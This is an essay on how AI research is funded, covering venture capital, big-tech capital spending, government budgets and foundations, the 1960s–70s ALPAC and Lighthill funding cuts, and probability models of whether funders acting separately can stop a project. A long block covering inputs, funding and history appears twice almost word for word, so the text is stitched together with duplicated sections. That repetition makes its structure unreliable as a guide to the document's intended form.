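# Distributed control over AI research: who can stop it, and how funders, firms and governments could act together

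## Who pays for AI research and who carries it out

Artificial intelligence (AI) research means building computer systems that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as translating, writing programs or proving theorems, and studying how those systems behave. Investors, technology companies, governments and foundations in many countries pay for it, but none of them directs all of it. Some researchers, officials and heads of AI companies now think that parts of this work are so dangerous that they should be stopped or slowed. Similar disputes have arisen in cryptography and biology.

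Who can stop a line of AI research depends heavily on what the research needs. A doctoral student with a new idea about training small models needs a stipend and some rented chips, and can try hundreds of other universities if one turns the idea down. A company that wants to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) needs billions of dollars and years of guaranteed access to data centres, which very few organisations can supply.

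### The four inputs

AI research requires money, skilled people, computing power and published ideas. Different parties control each of these, and some have much more control over their input than others.

Of the inputs to AI research, money has the most holders. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур играет по-крупному* reports that CB Insights, which tracks investment in young companies, counted about 10,000 active venture investors in the first quarter of 2026, including some 3,500 in the US, 3,300 in Asia and 2,500 in Europe. Venture investors buy shares in young private companies, hoping to sell them for much more later. The number had fallen by a tenth in three months, and many of those investors never put money into AI, so it gives only an order of magnitude. It also leaves out government agencies, foundations and companies that pay for research out of their own revenue.

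Skilled people are scarcer than money, but funders can't stop them from leaving. A researcher whose employer drops a project can resign and take their knowledge elsewhere. In 2021, Dario Amodei and several colleagues who had left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI models. A few companies own most of it. Even Anthropic rents compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, which draws on the prospectus the company published before selling shares to the public, it has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. The chips come from a handful of suppliers, and US export controls, which require a licence for sales abroad, keep many of the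 best ones out of China.

Once research is published, anyone can build on it. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Several companies also publish finished models as "open weights", which means anyone can download and alter the numbers that make up the model. A company can start publishing less, as the leading ones have done, but it can't take back what it has already published.

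### Private money

CB Insights put worldwide venture funding for January to September 2026 at $698.3 billion, twice the figure of a year earlier, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies raised $495.5 billion of that. OpenAI, with $132 billion, and Anthropic, with $95 billion, together raised about a third of the worldwide total.

Crunchbase, another data company, puts all venture funding over the same nine months at $679 billion, as National Law Review reports. That is close to CB Insights' total, but the gap is much wider for AI alone. Tracxn, a third data company, counted $383.5 billion, according to ETV Bharat's *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (2026). That is $112 billion less than CB Insights' AI figure, probably because the two firms define "AI company" differently and include different kinds of deal. Dividing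 one firm's AI figure by another's venture total would therefore not give a meaningful estimate of AI's share of venture funding.

All the firms that track this funding agree that a few companies receive most of the money. Crunchbase found that about a third of third-quarter venture funding went to 27 companies. PitchBook (2026) reports that, from their founding to the end of June, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion. The median venture deal across all industries was $3.4 million in CB Insights' nine-month figures.

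Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture of who funds a single frontier developer. According to Hindustan Times, Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, and Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion. Lenders also fund Anthropic indirectly. A company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, with the chipmaker Broadcom backing the debt. The first of these arrangements raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another for $63 billion. Customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The prospectus also opened the way for stock-market investors, through a share sale that Hindustan Times said could raise as much as $100 billion.

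These funders could probably have stopped Anthropic a few years ago by refusing it new money. By mid-2026, however, the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and had just made its first quarterly operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. It still needs outside help to pay for the $417 billion of computing and infrastructure it has committed to since the end of 2025, under agreements of one to twenty years. Investors who refused new money would therefore limit how fast Anthropic grows, but would find it much harder to end its current research.

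Little of this spending is research in the strict sense. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). That kind of compute is used to answer customers' questions as well as to train new models. OpenAI's 2025 costs were higher, at $34 billion, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a journalist's account of OpenAI's audited statement and not on a public filing.

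The largest sums come from companies that spend their own revenue. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720 to 740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies their guidance to investors. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these four now means mainly data centres and chips.

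That figure covers more than AI research, although quite a lot of commentary treats it as the cost of that research. The machines also run search engines, video sites and the ordinary software of cloud customers. Alphabet told investors that roughly 35% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on data centres, which last up to 40 years, and the rest on servers and networking equipment. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent that quarter, $51.1 billion was for its cloud division, AWS, and the rest was for assets outside it. Researchers' salaries, on the other hand, mostly don't appear in capital expenditure.

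Adding capital expenditure to venture funding would also count some dollars twice. For example, Amazon invests in Anthropic, which is venture funding, Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon spends that payment on more chips, which is capital expenditure. Critics call such arrangements circular deals. The capital expenditure figures are still a reliable guide to who will own the compute. In most of the world outside China, it will be these four companies and a few newer ones.

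Until recently these companies could pay for all this without outside money, but that is changing. Fitzgerald calculates that their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, down 70% from a year before. For Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, it was negative in the latest quarter. In October, Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion in outside funding. If this continues, bondholders and banks will also be able to affect at least the pace of building by refusing to lend.

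Chinese technology companies also pay for AI research from their own revenue, on a smaller scale. Alibaba, an online retailer and the country's largest cloud company, announced in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and has since said it will spend more. Amazon spent more than the original pledge in a single quarter of 2026. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models startled investors in early 2025, began inside a hedge fund, which funded it from its profits, so it did not have to persuade outside investors.

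Sovereign wealth funds, which invest states' surpluses, are the remaining large group of funders, and the Gulf states' funds are prominent among them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), and Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI. The funds seldom disclose how much they paid. The totals above already include their money, because they invested through funding rounds that are counted as venture capital.

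### Public money and foundations

Governments' AI research budgets are small compared with these sums. The US administration asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so the whole federal request would have covered less than two months of it.

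The $2.8 billion includes the AI portion of programmes that mainly serve some other purpose. Programmes devoted to AI make up $1.83 billion of it, down from an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. Eighteen agencies and offices share the $1.83 billion, and none accounts for as much as a quarter. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, has the largest share at $412 million, followed by the Department of War with $340 million, the Department of Energy with $313 million and the military research agency DARPA with $242 million. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, takes part in the programme but is not listed in the table of agency totals, so the true figure is presumably somewhat higher.

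Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, and the administration has asked Congress to cut that to about $4.0 billion for 2027, including $655.2 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress doesn't have to agree. NSF estimates that the cut would reduce the share of competitive proposals it can fund from 18% to 7%. This would mostly affect university researchers, not frontier companies.

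At the same time, the administration is putting more money into AI as a tool for other sciences. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to problems in energy, manufacturing and biotechnology (Liu 2026, *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The 2027 request also includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge (Buntz 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). It is unclear how much these sums overlap, and much of the money will go to physicists and biologists who use AI but do not plan to make it more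 capable.

The European Commission estimates that the European Union spends roughly €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programmes. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Private companies had pledged most of that, and €20 billion is for a few very large data centres where European developers could train models. The €200 billion is a target for investment over several years, so it should be counted separately from the annual research budget.

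China's government instead sets up investment funds that buy shares in companies, and hopes that private investors will follow. The biggest is a national venture capital guidance fund with a planned size of 1 trillion yuan (about $144 billion), which Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* says is for young companies in "hard tech" generally. A national fund for the AI industry alone has 60 billion yuan, according to 24 Chasa's *Обемът на основната индустрия за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. Cities also have their own funds. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that Guangzhou opened a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, with the municipal government contributing at most 35%, and that state-owned enterprises in the city already oversaw nearly 200 funds that give AI priority.

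These numbers can't be compared directly with the American $2.8 billion. They are the intended sizes of funds that will invest over many years, they include private money, and the Guangzhou fund, unlike a research grant, must earn at least 4% a year. Still, the funds have changed who pays, with the state replacing foreign investors who withdrew. Wang reports in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that foreign investors took part in deals worth 54.8% of Chinese venture funding in 2018 and about 20% in 2023, as tension with the US grew.

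Foundations contribute the least, and their money matters mainly in areas that companies neglect. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical safety work in one call for proposals in 2025. That autumn, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a joint programme mostly concerned with AI's effects on society. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, builds fully open models with money from several sources. NSF has put $75 million and the chip designer Nvidia $77 million into a project the institute leads to give scientists open AI models.

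### When a few agencies paid for most of it

AI once had fewer funders. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for most of the work at the leading American centres, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In Britain nearly all AI research depended on the Science Research Council. Anyone who wanted to stop a line of research then had to convince only a few officials, and twice a critical report nearly stopped one.

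In 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation research, the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and the CIA, wanted to know whether they were getting anything for their money. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, that there was no shortage of human translators, and that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended that the agencies support basic research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators. The agencies had spent around $20 million on machine translation by then, and over the next few years they stopped funding most of it.

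The work continued elsewhere. Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown University's translation project, started a company called Systran. The US Air Force used its system to read Russian from 1970, so part of the American government kept paying after the report. Canada, which needed translation between English and French, supported a group in Montreal whose program was translating public weather forecasts by 1977. Researchers in Grenoble and the Soviet Union also continued. The European Commission bought Systran in 1976 and started a large research programme a few years later. In the early 1980s, the Japanese government and Japanese electronics companies invested heavily. American research funding recovered around 1990, after IBM researchers had shown that a program could learn to translate using statistics from large collections of translated text. DARPA then funded further work on this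 approach.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI as a whole, and published the result in 1973. Lighthill thought well of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but poorly of the work on robots and general problem-solving programs that researchers hoped would join the two. His main technical complaint was that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a toy example fails on a real one. He and others called this the combinatorial explosion.

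The council cut its support, and the robotics work at Edinburgh, then the strongest in Europe, suffered most. It is uncertain how much of this Lighthill caused. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council guided Lighthill before the review began, which suggests that some of its officials already had doubts. AI research in Britain shrank, but groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex kept going. Some people left. Geoffrey Hinton, who took a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and later became one of the founders of modern neural networks, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California. Funding returned in 1983, when the British government responded to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan launched the year before to build computers that could reason. The government's Alvey Programme was worth about £350 million, including industry's share, and a good part of it was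 for AI. DARPA began a large programme of its own the same year.

Pierce's committee and Lighthill both judged the research on its promise. They thought it wasn't working, and neither thought it was dangerous. The episodes are therefore limited as evidence about stopping research because of its risks, though I think the limit applies in only one direction.

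## Who pays for AI research and who carries it out

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build computer systems that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as translating, writing programs or proving theorems, and study how those systems behave. Investors, technology companies, governments and foundations in many countries pay for this research, and none of them directs all of it. Some researchers, officials and heads of AI companies now think parts of it are dangerous enough to stop or slow down. Similar disputes have arisen before in cryptography and biology.

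Who could stop a line of AI research depends heavily on what the research needs. A doctoral student with a new idea about training small models needs a stipend and some rented chips, and can try hundreds of other universities if one turns the idea down. A company that wants to train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) needs billions of dollars and years of guaranteed access to data centres, which very few organisations can supply.

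### The four inputs

AI research needs money, skilled people, computing power and published ideas. Different parties control each of these, and some have much tighter control than others.

Of the resources AI research needs, money has the most holders. CB Insights, which tracks investment in young companies, counted about 10,000 active venture investors in the first quarter of 2026, including some 3,500 in the US, 3,300 in Asia and 2,500 in Europe, according to Kommersant's *Мировой венчур играет по-крупному*. Venture investors buy shares in young private companies, hoping to sell them for much more later. The number had fallen by a tenth in three months and includes many who never invest in AI, so it gives only an order of magnitude. Government agencies, foundations and companies that spend their own revenue on research also fund AI work.

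Skilled people are scarcer than money, and no funder controls where they work. If an employer drops a project, a researcher can resign and take the knowledge elsewhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021 when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A small number of companies own most of it. Even Anthropic rents compute. It has committed at least $114.5 billion to Google through 2033, $110 billion to Amazon through 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to the prospectus it published before selling shares to the public, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The chips come from a handful of suppliers, and US export controls (rules that require a licence for sales abroad) keep many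 of the best ones out of China.

Published ideas are open to anyone who can read them. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. Several companies also publish finished models as "open weights", so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and alter them. A company that decides to publish less can't take back what it has already released.

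### Private money

Worldwide venture funding reached $698.3 billion from January to September 2026, twice the figure a year earlier, according to CB Insights data reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). AI companies raised $495.5 billion of that. OpenAI raised $132 billion and Anthropic $95 billion, together about a third of all venture funding.

Crunchbase, a data company like CB Insights, counted $679 billion in all venture funding over the same nine months, as National Law Review reports. That is close to CB Insights' total. The gap is much wider for AI alone. ETV Bharat's *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (2026) reports that Tracxn, another data company, counted $383.5 billion, $112 billion less than CB Insights. The most likely reason is that they define "AI company" differently and include different kinds of deal. Dividing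 one firm's AI figure by another's venture total would therefore not give a meaningful figure for AI's share of venture funding.

A few companies receive much of the money. Crunchbase found that 27 companies took about a third of third-quarter venture funding. PitchBook (2026) reports that, from their founding to the end of June, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion. By comparison, the median venture deal across all industries was $3.4 million in CB Insights' nine-month figures.

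Anthropic's accounts show unusually clearly who funds a frontier developer. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more, while Google has invested about $23 billion and promised $20 billion. Lenders also supply money indirectly. A company set up only for this purpose borrows money, buys chips with it and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first of these arrangements raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another for $63 billion. Customers brought Anthropic $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. The prospectus also opened the way for a public share sale, which Hindustan Times said could raise as much as $100 billion.

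A few years ago, these funders could probably have stopped Anthropic by refusing it new money. But by mid-2026 the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments and had just made its first quarterly operating profit, of nearly $1 billion. It still needs outside help to pay for the $417 billion of computing and infrastructure it has committed to since the end of 2025, under agreements of one to twenty years. Investors who held back would therefore limit how fast Anthropic grows, but would find it much harder to end its current research.

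Not all of this spending is research. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on compute and infrastructure, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). The company uses that compute both to train new models and to answer customers' questions. OpenAI's costs were higher, at $34 billion in 2025, and it paid close to half of that to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a journalist's account of OpenAI's audited statement and not on a public filing.

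The largest sums come from companies that spend their own revenue. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together expect to spend $720 to 740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tallies their guidance to investors. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for these four companies are now mainly data centres and chips.

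That figure covers more than AI research, because the machines also run search engines, video sites and the ordinary software of cloud customers. Alphabet told investors that roughly 35% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on data centres, which last up to 40 years, and the rest on servers and networking equipment. Amazon spent $78.7 billion that quarter, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud division, AWS, and the rest was for assets outside it. But capital expenditure mostly excludes researchers' salaries.

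Adding capital expenditure to venture funding would count some dollars twice. For example, Amazon invests in Anthropic, which counts as venture funding. Anthropic pays Amazon for compute, and Amazon spends the payment on more chips, which counts as capital expenditure. Critics call these circular deals. The capital expenditure figures do show that these four companies will own most of the compute outside China.

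Until recently they could pay for all this without asking anyone else for money. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure) was $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, Fitzgerald calculates, down 70% from a year before, and for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta it was negative in the latest quarter. In late October Meta was trying to raise as much as $95 billion, according to Hindustan Times. If this goes on, bondholders and banks will also be able to at least slow the building by refusing to lend.

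Chinese technology companies also fund AI research from their own revenue, on a smaller scale. Alibaba, an online retailer with a large cloud business, said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and has since said it will spend more. Amazon spent more than that in a single quarter of 2026. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models startled investors in early 2025, began inside a hedge fund and was funded by its profits, so at that stage it had no outside investors to persuade.

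The remaining large group is sovereign wealth funds, through which states invest their surpluses. Gulf states' funds are prominent among them. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has bought into OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX), and Qatar's fund has bought into Anthropic and xAI. These funds seldom disclose what they paid. They invested through the kind of funding rounds that venture capital totals already cover, so adding their money to those totals would also count dollars twice.

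### Public money and foundations

Governments' AI research budgets are small compared with these sums. The US administration asked Congress for $2.8 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, so the whole federal request would have covered less than two months of that bill.

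The $2.8 billion includes the AI portion of programmes that mainly serve some other purpose. Programmes devoted to AI make up $1.83 billion of it, down from an estimated $2.36 billion in 2025. Eighteen agencies and offices share the $1.83 billion, and none has as much as a quarter of it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, has the most, $412 million, followed by the Department of War with $340 million, the Department of Energy with $313 million and the military research agency DARPA with $242 million. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, takes part in the programme but is missing from the table of agency totals, so the true figure is presumably somewhat higher.

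Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for 2026, and the administration has asked Congress to cut that to about $4.0 billion for 2027, including $655.2 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Congress does not have to approve the request. If it did, NSF estimates that the share of competitive proposals it can fund would fall from 18% to 7%. The cut would mostly affect university researchers, with little effect on frontier companies.

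At the same time, the administration is putting more money into AI as a tool for other sciences. In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered $293 million for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to problems in energy, manufacturing and biotechnology (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). In July the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, to come from the budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The 2027 request also includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). These sums may well overlap, and much of the money will go to physicists and biologists who use AI but have no plans to make it more capable.

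The European Commission estimates that the European Union spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programmes. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilise" €200 billion. Most of that is private pledges, and €20 billion is for a few very large data centres where European developers could train models. The €200 billion is a target for investment over several years, so it is not directly comparable with the annual research budget.

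The Chinese government sets up investment funds that buy shares in companies, and hopes that private investors will follow. The biggest is a national venture capital guidance fund with a planned size of 1 trillion yuan (about $144 billion), which is for young companies in "hard tech" generally, according to Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation*. A national fund for the AI industry alone has 60 billion yuan, according to 24 Chasa's *Обемът на основната индустрия за изкуствен интелект в Китай*. Cities also have their own funds. Macao News' *Guangzhou launches 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader* reports that Guangzhou opened a 20 billion yuan AI fund in April 2026, with the municipal government contributing at most 35%, and that state-owned enterprises in the city already oversaw nearly 200 funds that give AI priority.

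These numbers are not directly comparable with the American $2.8 billion, because they are the intended sizes of funds that will invest over years and can include private money. The Guangzhou fund also has to earn at least 4% a year, a requirement no research grant has. Still, the funds have changed who pays. Wang, in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of the value of Chinese venture funding in 2018 to about 20% in 2023, as tension with the US grew. More recently, the state has been replacing that foreign money.

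Foundations pay for the least AI research, and their money matters mainly in areas that companies neglect. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, offered about $40 million for technical safety work in one call for proposals in 2025. That autumn, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a joint programme mostly about AI's effects on society. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, builds fully open models. Its work also draws on money from government and industry. NSF has put $75 million and the chip designer Nvidia $77 million into a project it leads to build open AI infrastructure for scientists.

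### When a few agencies paid for most of it

AI research used to have fewer funders. In the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for most of the work at the leading American centres, MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In Britain nearly all AI research depended on the Science Research Council. Anyone who wanted to stop a line of research then had to convince only a few officials, and critical reports twice came close to stopping one.

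In 1964 the American agencies that paid for machine translation research, NSF, the Department of Defense and the CIA, wanted to know whether they were getting anything for their money. The National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 the committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, that there was no shortage of human translators, and that there was no foreseeable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended that the agencies support basic research in computational linguistics and tools to help human translators. The agencies had spent around $20 million on machine translation by then, and over the next few years they stopped funding most of it.

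Work continued elsewhere. Peter Toma, who had worked on the translation project at Georgetown University, started a company called Systran. The US Air Force used its system to read Russian from 1970, so one part of the American government kept paying after the report. Canada, which needed official texts in both English and French, supported a group in Montreal whose program was translating public weather forecasts by 1977. Researchers in Grenoble and the Soviet Union also continued. The European Commission bought a version of Systran in 1976 and started a large research programme a few years later, and in the early 1980s the Japanese government and Japanese electronics companies invested heavily. Substantial American research funding returned around 1990, after IBM researchers had shown that a program could learn to translate by using statistics from large collections of translated text.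 DARPA then paid for further work on this approach.

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review AI as a whole, and published the result in 1973. Lighthill thought well of industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but poorly of the work on robots and general problem-solving programs that researchers hoped would connect the two. His main technical complaint was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so fast with the size of the problem that a method that works on a toy example fails on a real one.

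The council cut its support, and the robotics work at Edinburgh suffered most. It is unclear how much of this was Lighthill's doing. The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer, which suggests that some of its officials already had doubts. AI research in Britain shrank, but groups at Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex kept going. Some researchers left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who took a doctorate at Edinburgh in 1978 and later became one of the founders of modern neural networks. He had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California. British funding returned in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan launched in 1982 to build computers that could reason. In 1983 the British government set up the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million including industry's share, with AI as one of its main subjects. DARPA began a large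 programme of its own the same year.

Pierce's committee and Lighthill judged the research on its promise and thought it wasn't working. Neither thought it was dangerous, so the two episodes are odd precedents for restraint on grounds of risk. When a funder drops a subject because it looks hopeless, rivals have little reason to rush in, so these refusals should have been easy to sustain. But others continued the work, and funding returned after about ten years in Britain and a little over twenty in the US. Rivals have a much stronger reason to take up research that people fear because it works.

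### Small-scale research and frontier training

Small-scale research now happens in far more places than it did in 1973. China's industry ministry counts more than 6,600 AI companies in the country, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона*. Looser definitions give far larger numbers. Wang cites roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that closed or deregistered within two years. CB Insights recorded about 8,200 AI investment deals worldwide in nine months. University groups, government laboratories and hobbyists also do small-scale research, but nobody has counted them. Small-scale researchers test training methods on small models, study how open-weight models work, or adapt them to new uses. Some of this work costs only a few hundred dollars, and most of it costs no more than a few million.

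There is no register of who can train frontier models, and the number depends on how far behind the leader a model can be and still count. A generous list would have about ten names. In the US they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. In China, where the best models trail by some months, they are DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and two or three younger companies. No university is on the list. Europe's strongest candidate, the French company Mistral, raised $3.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is a large sum by European standards but less than half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of the year. The list could grow, as investors also gave $5 billion that quarter to Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024. Still, anyone who wanted to stop frontier training could list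 whom to persuade: the heads of about ten companies, the owners of the data centres they rent, and the governments in Washington and Beijing. Nobody could draw up such a list for a technique that one person can test on rented chips.

The line between the two shifts as chips get cheaper and methods improve. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, then one of the most capable language models, for fear of misuse. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained an equivalent model in a day for $672 in rented compute.

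## Why one refusal rarely stops a project

Someone who wants to stop a line of research can try to persuade the researchers or their funders. In the early 2010s a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, argued for persuading funders, under the heading *Persuade Grantmaking Organizations that Certain Lines of Research are Dangerous*. The commenter reasoned that there are many researchers for each grantmaker, so persuading one grantmaker has more effect. Grantmakers also have less of a personal stake in the research, and so less reason to talk themselves into it. Finally, they are more likely to care about what is good for society, while researchers may care more about status or about solving problems for their own sake. The commenter had never worked in academia and asked readers to say if this picture of it was wrong.

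In university research, a few officials at an agency such as NSF handle proposals from thousands of researchers. But the agency asks other researchers in the field to judge those proposals, and these reviewers may be as attached to the subject as the applicants are.

The second and third reasons mostly don't apply to companies and investors. Google pays its own AI researchers and owns part of Anthropic, so it has a very large stake in the work. A venture investor has a duty to earn a return for the people whose money it invests.

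A participant in the same LessWrong thread, *Brainstorming additional AI risk reduction ideas*, wrote that angel investors (wealthy people who back very young companies) and venture capitalists were funding most research on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at nearly everything. The thread's examples were two start-ups, DeepMind and Vicarious. Peter Thiel's group had invested in both, even though Thiel knew about the safety worries. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and after that DeepMind's work could continue without the agreement of anyone outside Google.

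The participants also disagreed about which research was dangerous. One participant, replying to the proposal, singled out work on AI that understands its own hardware and pursues goals in the real world. The participant suggested that the only people doing such work might be at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit set up by people who feared AI, and that grantmakers should in that case stop funding the institute.

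### How the odds change with the number of funders

Suppose 20 funders could each pay for a whole project, and each refuses with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the project has about an 88% chance of finding a funder. If each funder refuses with probability 0.99, that chance is still about 18%.

Now suppose the project is so expensive that it needs five of the 20 funders. If each refuses with probability 0.9, two agree on average, and the chance that five or more agree is about 4%. If each refuses with probability 0.99, that chance is roughly one in 700,000.

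Persuading funders one at a time to refuse is far more effective at stopping expensive research than cheap research. If each of the world's roughly 10,000 active venture investors independently had a 99.99% chance of turning down a small project, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one would fund it.

Frontier training is closer to the expensive project, but it is harder to stop than the number of funders suggests, because funders differ enormously in size. Alphabet can pay for a frontier model by itself, and one hedge fund's profits were enough to start DeepSeek. If any one of the 20 funders can pay alone, the project needs only that one, and its high cost gives much less protection against it going ahead.

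Real funders don't decide independently, because they read the same reports and often invest in the same rounds. In the extreme case, where all 20 always make the same decision, the chance of funding is 10% however many of them a project needs. That lowers the cheap project's chance from 88% and raises the expensive one's from 4%.

For a case in between, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that some success makes the research fashionable. Each funder refuses with probability 0.54 if that happens and 0.99 if it doesn't, so the average probability of refusal is still 0.9.

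| How the 20 funders decide | Chance of funding if one is enough | Chance of funding if five are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 88% | 4% |
| Partly under a shared influence | 35% | 20% |
| All alike | 10% | 10% |

A warning that nearly every funder accepts is most useful against cheap research, because one funder who ignores it could keep the work going. Shared enthusiasm among funders matters most for expensive research, because it brings in many of them at once. The doubling of venture funding in 2026 looks a lot like this kind of enthusiasm.

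A refusal can also make the next funder more willing, because an investor who arrives after others have left may get a larger share of the company for less money. This is one way substitution happens, where a second funder, firm or country takes up what the first refused.

### The unilateralist's curse

Greed could lead one funder in 20 to approve a project the rest think harmful, but so could an honest mistake, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every agent wants what is best for everybody, estimates the project's value with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact harmful, each agent wrongly approves it with some probability p, and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the same formula as in the example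 of the 20 funders, with 1 − p as the chance of refusal.

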